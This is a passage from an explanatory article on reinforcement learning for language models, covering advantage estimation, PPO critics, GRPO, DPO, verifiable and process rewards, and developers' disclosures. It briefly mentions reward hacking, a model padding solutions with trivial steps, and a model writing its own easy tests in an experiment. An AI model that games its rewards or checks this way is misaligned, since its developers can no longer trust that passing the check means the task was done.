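| 3 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| 4 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

When λ is 0, the mistake gets most of the blame, but when λ is 1, the harmless first token gets as much blame as the second. The first token also gets credit whenever the rest of the answer goes well, so this evens out, but only over many answers. The advantages depend more on the critic when λ is 0. If the critic's estimate had stayed at 0.5 to the end, the mistake would have had an advantage of 0 and the last token an advantage of −0.5.

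The last column always equals the final reward minus the critic's estimate. Writing out the sum with γ = λ = 1 shows why:

A_t = [r_t + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)] + [r_{t+1} + V(s_{t+2}) − V(s_{t+1})] + …

The later estimates cancel, as they did in the sum of regrets, and the value after the last token is 0. This leaves

A_t = R − V(s_t),

where R is the sum of the remaining rewards, which here is just the final score. No estimate of a later state remains, so the advantage involves no bootstrapping. The critic's own training target is A_t + V(s_t), which equals R, so the critic doesn't bootstrap either. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, train their models with these settings. A system can therefore compute TD errors for every token and still learn entirely from complete returns.

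The critic is still useful as a baseline. Subtracting its estimate from the reward reduces the noise in the update without biasing it, because the estimate doesn't depend on which token the model chooses next. For example, if the model gets an easy question right 90% of the time, a right answer has an advantage of 0.1 and a wrong one has an advantage of −0.9.

A fixed λ below 1 works badly for long answers. With λ at 0.95, the TD error at the end of a 1,000-token answer is multiplied by about 6 × 10⁻²³ in the first token's advantage. Wei and colleagues use a formula from an earlier system, VAPO, that sets λ to 1 − 1/(αH) for an answer of H tokens. With α at 1.5, the complete return gets about half the weight at the first token, however long the answer is. With α at 0.1, its weight is less than 0.01%, so the advantage relies almost entirely on the critic.

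### Replacing the critic with a group of answers

The critic is usually another large network, and Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, note that it roughly doubles the memory needed for training. *Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in 2024, removes it. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is

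(its score − the group's average score) / the standard deviation of the group's scores.

If one of four answers scores 1 and the others score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The answer that scored 1 gets an advantage of 1.73, and each of the others gets −0.58. If all four score the same, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

Subtracting the average removes any constant that the reward model adds to the scores of all answers to a prompt, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the scores. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division because dividing gives extra weight to groups whose scores barely differ.

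GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If the group average in the example above were 0.5, all four tokens would get −0.5 before the division, including the two after the mistake. *SAPO* (2026) points out two other drawbacks. GRPO needs additional answers for each prompt, and it has no critic that could apply what it learned in one state to another.

The scores can come from a reward model or a checking program. Switching from PPO to GRPO changes how the learner estimates advantages but can leave this feedback the same.

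### Direct preference optimisation

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs neither a critic nor a separate reward model. It starts from the usual RLHF objective, which is to maximise the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy and a reference model, usually the model before this stage of training. The best policy for this objective is

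π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp[r(x, y)/β] / Z(x),

where x is the prompt, y is the answer, r is its reward, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. For example, if the reference model gives two answers equal probability and their rewards are 1 and 0, the best policy picks the first 73% of the time when β is 1, and more than 99.9% of the time when β is 0.1.

Solving this equation for the reward gives

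r(x, y) = β log[π\*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

Z(x) would be very hard to calculate, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the gap between two rewards, and Z(x) is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(h₁ − h₂)]), where h = β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)].

Training adjusts the policy to make the choices people made as probable as possible under this formula, just as training an ordinary reward model adjusts its scores. If the policy has doubled the first answer's probability and halved the second's, the formula predicts that people will prefer the first in 80% of comparisons when β is 1, but only 53% when β is 0.1. Contrastive preference learning extends this approach to tasks with many steps.

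The formula treats a whole answer as one action. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues argued in *From r to Q\** (2024) that DPO nevertheless learns a Q-function over tokens. For the best policy under the same objective, each token a in state s satisfies

β log[π\*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)] = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where Q and V include the penalty for moving away from the reference model. The next state s′ is certain, so Q(s, a) = r + V(s′), an identity that Chen and colleagues also use. The right-hand side is therefore r + V(s′) − V(s), which is a TD error with γ at 1. If training has raised a token's probability from 20% to 40% and β is 1, the implied TD error is log 2, or about 0.69.

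Summing the token-level advantages over an answer cancels the intermediate values, as in GAE, and leaves the total reward minus V(prompt). V(prompt) equals β log Z(x), which cancels when DPO compares two answers to the same prompt. DPO can therefore fit token-level advantages using only comparisons of complete answers, without bootstrapping.

The argument concerns the best policy, so it assumes unlimited comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry model. These would determine the probability of every complete answer, and therefore of every token. A limited set of comparisons directly constrains only the totals for complete answers. If people reject the four-token answer, DPO lowers its overall probability, but the comparison doesn't show that the second token was at fault. The model can learn that only from other comparisons, such as one between two answers that differ after the first token.

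### Rewards from a checker

For some tasks, a program can compute the reward, so nobody has to infer it from comparisons. The program checks a final number against the known answer, or runs code against tests, and returns 1 or 0. Researchers call this *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The reward is again an observed number, as in backgammon, although it still comes only at the end.

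DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-known early example. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that DeepSeek trained it from a base model using GRPO and two rule-based rewards, one for accuracy and one for format. DeepSeek avoided a neural reward model because it found that large-scale training with one could lead to reward hacking.

As with other observed rewards, random errors do less harm than systematic ones. If a checker randomly rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones, the average reward is 0.9 for a right answer and 0.05 for a wrong one. But a checker that always accepts a certain kind of wrong answer trains the model to produce that kind of answer. If a checker rejects every right answer to a problem, all the answers in the group get a reward of 0, so the model learns nothing from that problem under GRPO.

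The designer also has to assume that passing the check means the model has done the task. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a guess passes a quarter of the time, and GRPO then reinforces both the guess and the reasoning before it. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) notes that rewarding only outcomes can improve accuracy while leaving the reasoning brittle or logically inconsistent. The model must also be unable to influence the check, but in the experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, a model wrote its own easy tests.

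### Do long tasks need a critic?

After DeepSeek-R1, most open-source developers dropped critics. Several groups brought them back in 2026, mainly for *agent* tasks, in which a model works through many rounds of tool use before it gets a reward.

Wei and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, with more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them on language models. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on maths problems and a 4-billion-parameter model on tasks solved by typing commands into a terminal. In the policy update, they varied only the batch size, meaning the number of attempts per update.

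| **Task** | **Small batches** | **Large batches** |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | PPO ahead by 1.9–2.7 points, with 4 or 16 attempts | GRPO level or ahead, with 1,024 or 4,096 attempts |
| Terminal | PPO ahead by up to 5.9 points, with 128 or 512 attempts | All methods within 0.6 points, with 2,048 attempts |

The results fit the usual trade-off between bias and variance, since larger batches average out noise without a critic but can't remove the bias from an inaccurate one. In maths, GRPO beat the version of PPO with the most bootstrapping once batches reached 1,024, but only tied with the versions that used little.

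The critic saved computing only with few attempts per update. In the terminal tasks, PPO with 128 attempts per update matched GRPO with 512, using an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. With 2,048 attempts, GRPO matched PPO using 18–29% less computing. The terminal results come from one training run per setting, and the critics had access to information hidden from the policy, such as the reference answer or the grading tests.

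Most of this benefit may not depend on bootstrapping. Wei and colleagues also tested PPO in simulated control tasks with λ set to 1, which uses the critic only as a baseline. Its scores were within 0.004 of lightly bootstrapped PPO's at every batch size, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Developers have another reason to avoid groups in agent tasks, where some attempts take much longer than others. Training on a group can't start until its slowest attempt finishes, and the policy keeps being updated in the meantime. Hou and colleagues instead sample one attempt per prompt and train on it as soon as it finishes, using a critic to estimate the advantages. Using a model with 30 billion parameters, they compared this method, SAO, with a version of GRPO that had the same safeguards against outdated data.

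| **Benchmark** | **GRPO** | **SAO** |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 93.5% | 97.3% |
| BeyondAIME (harder maths) | 70.8% | 74.8% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 27.0% | 29.8% |

The software result is a difference of 14 tasks out of 500, so it is weaker evidence than the consistent lead across benchmarks. SAO also used 128 different prompts in each batch, while GRPO used 16 prompts eight times each. This variety alone doesn't explain the maths results, because the AIME score fell to 79.8% when Hou and colleagues replaced the critic with a running average of each prompt's recent rewards. But their batch size of 128 is in the range where Wei and colleagues found that critics help most, so GRPO might have matched SAO with larger batches.

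SAO's TD errors skip text that the model didn't write. When the model calls a tool, the TD error for the last token of the call uses the critic's estimate at the start of the model's next action, not at the start of the tool's output. Estimating values for each token also worked better than for each round of tool use. After 400 training steps, the model trained with the token-level critic scored 89.8% on AIME 2025, compared with 85.8% and 87.3% for two round-level versions.

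A critic needs careful training before it helps. Hou and colleagues trained their critic in advance, updated it twice for every policy update, and froze some of its layers. When they updated it only once per policy update, the AIME score fell from 97.3% to 95.0%, and when they didn't freeze the layers, it fell to 90.6%. *Li²SAO* (2026) identifies the errors of a critic that wasn't trained in advance as the main problem for this kind of method.

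Even a trained critic may fail to distinguish good steps from bad ones. Li and colleagues stopped answers at intermediate points and had the model finish them at least 128 times from each point, which gave a good estimate of the true chance of success. This chance often changed sharply within an answer, while the critic's estimate, V, barely changed. If V is nearly constant, the advantage R − V is nearly the same for every token, so PPO trains a critic but gets advantages much like GRPO's.

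The training target helps explain the flatness. With γ and λ at 1, the critic's target is the same number, R, at every token. Its average squared error over an answer is then

(average estimate − R)² + variance of the estimates within the answer.

The second term penalises the critic for changing its estimate partway through, even when the chance of success has changed. Neighbouring tokens also follow nearly the same text, so training on every token repeats almost the same update many times.

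Li and colleagues therefore trained the critic at only three well-separated points in each answer, plus a fourth near the end of long answers. The table shows average accuracy on seven maths benchmarks and six general reasoning benchmarks.

| **Method** | **4B model, maths** | **4B model, general** | **8B model, maths** | **8B model, general** |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 37.6% | 52.0% | 48.5% | 64.4% |
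| GRPO | 39.3% | 56.4% | 47.9% | 64.9% |
| PPO with the sparse critic | 45.6% | 59.3% | 50.5% | 66.4% |

The gain was much smaller for the 8-billion-parameter model, so it may not carry over to the largest models. The spacing of the points mattered as well as their number. With three points chosen at random, the smaller model scored 36.6% on maths, slightly worse than with ordinary PPO. Together with the results on batch size, this suggests that the results of comparisons between PPO and GRPO depend partly on how well the researchers trained the critic.

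### Rewards for individual steps

Designers can also reward each step of the reasoning with a *process reward model*, whereas an *outcome reward model* scores only the finished answer. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) cites several earlier results in which process reward models improved reasoning more than outcome reward models did, particularly in mathematics, but notes that judging steps is harder than judging outcomes.

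DeepSeek tried process rewards early in its work on R1 and gave them up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* lists DeepSeek's reasons: general reasoning doesn't divide neatly into steps, it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, and a model trained to judge steps invites reward hacking and needs retraining.

How the designer adds up the scores also matters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines a step's reward as the probability that the solution so far will lead to a correct answer, then sums these rewards over the steps. But this probability is a value, so summing it causes the same double counting as treating a trainer's praise as a reward. Without discounting, ten aimless steps at 50% earn a total of 5, while two good steps at 90% earn only 1.8. Rewarding the change in probability at each step would avoid this, because the changes add up to the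 final probability minus the initial one.

*Reward Granularity in RLVR* instead uses the proportion of correct steps, which doesn't automatically increase as a solution gets longer. A model could still raise this proportion from 75% to 90% by adding six trivial correct steps to a four-step solution with one mistake.

Process reward models can also give high scores to wrong solutions that read well. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this by centring process scores according to whether the final answer was right, then adding them to the outcome advantage. When the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, GRPO alone would provide no training signal, but the process scores still provide one because they differ between answers.

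Other methods rely more heavily on outcomes. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes Posterior GRPO, which rewards good reasoning about code only if the final program is correct, and PRIME, which derives step rewards from outcome labels without needing step labels. A critic also learns from outcomes and gives different tokens different credit.

### What developers disclose

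Developers of *open-weight* models, which anyone can download, have published the clearest accounts, and they use different methods. DeepSeek's model page for DeepSeek-V4 describes two stages of training. DeepSeek first trains separate specialist models for different domains, using supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning with GRPO. It then merges them into a single model through *on-policy distillation*, in which the single model writes its own answers and learns to match the specialists on them.

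Z.ai used GRPO for its earlier GLM models but switched to PPO with a critic for GLM-5.2. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that the new model's tasks ran so long that the team split attempts into pieces, which made them hard to average. Hou and colleagues, two of whom were interns at Z.ai, confirm that SAO was part of the model's training for agent tasks. Moonshot's report *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on text and images together.

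Readers can know which algorithm trained a model without knowing what feedback it used. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro* page also names GRPO, but lists the collection and labelling of the training data as undisclosed. DeepSeek's formal technical documentation for the model, published in April (DeepSeek, 2026), names no reinforcement learning method. It describes the data for this phase as question-and-answer pairs from its research team, a small portion of which may be based on user input. Neither document shows how much of the reward came from human comparisons and how much from checkers.

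OpenAI has not published the full training recipe for its reasoning models o1 and o3. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests that OpenAI trained them with process rewards as well as outcome rewards, but this is an inference from OpenAI's earlier research and a general description of o1's training.
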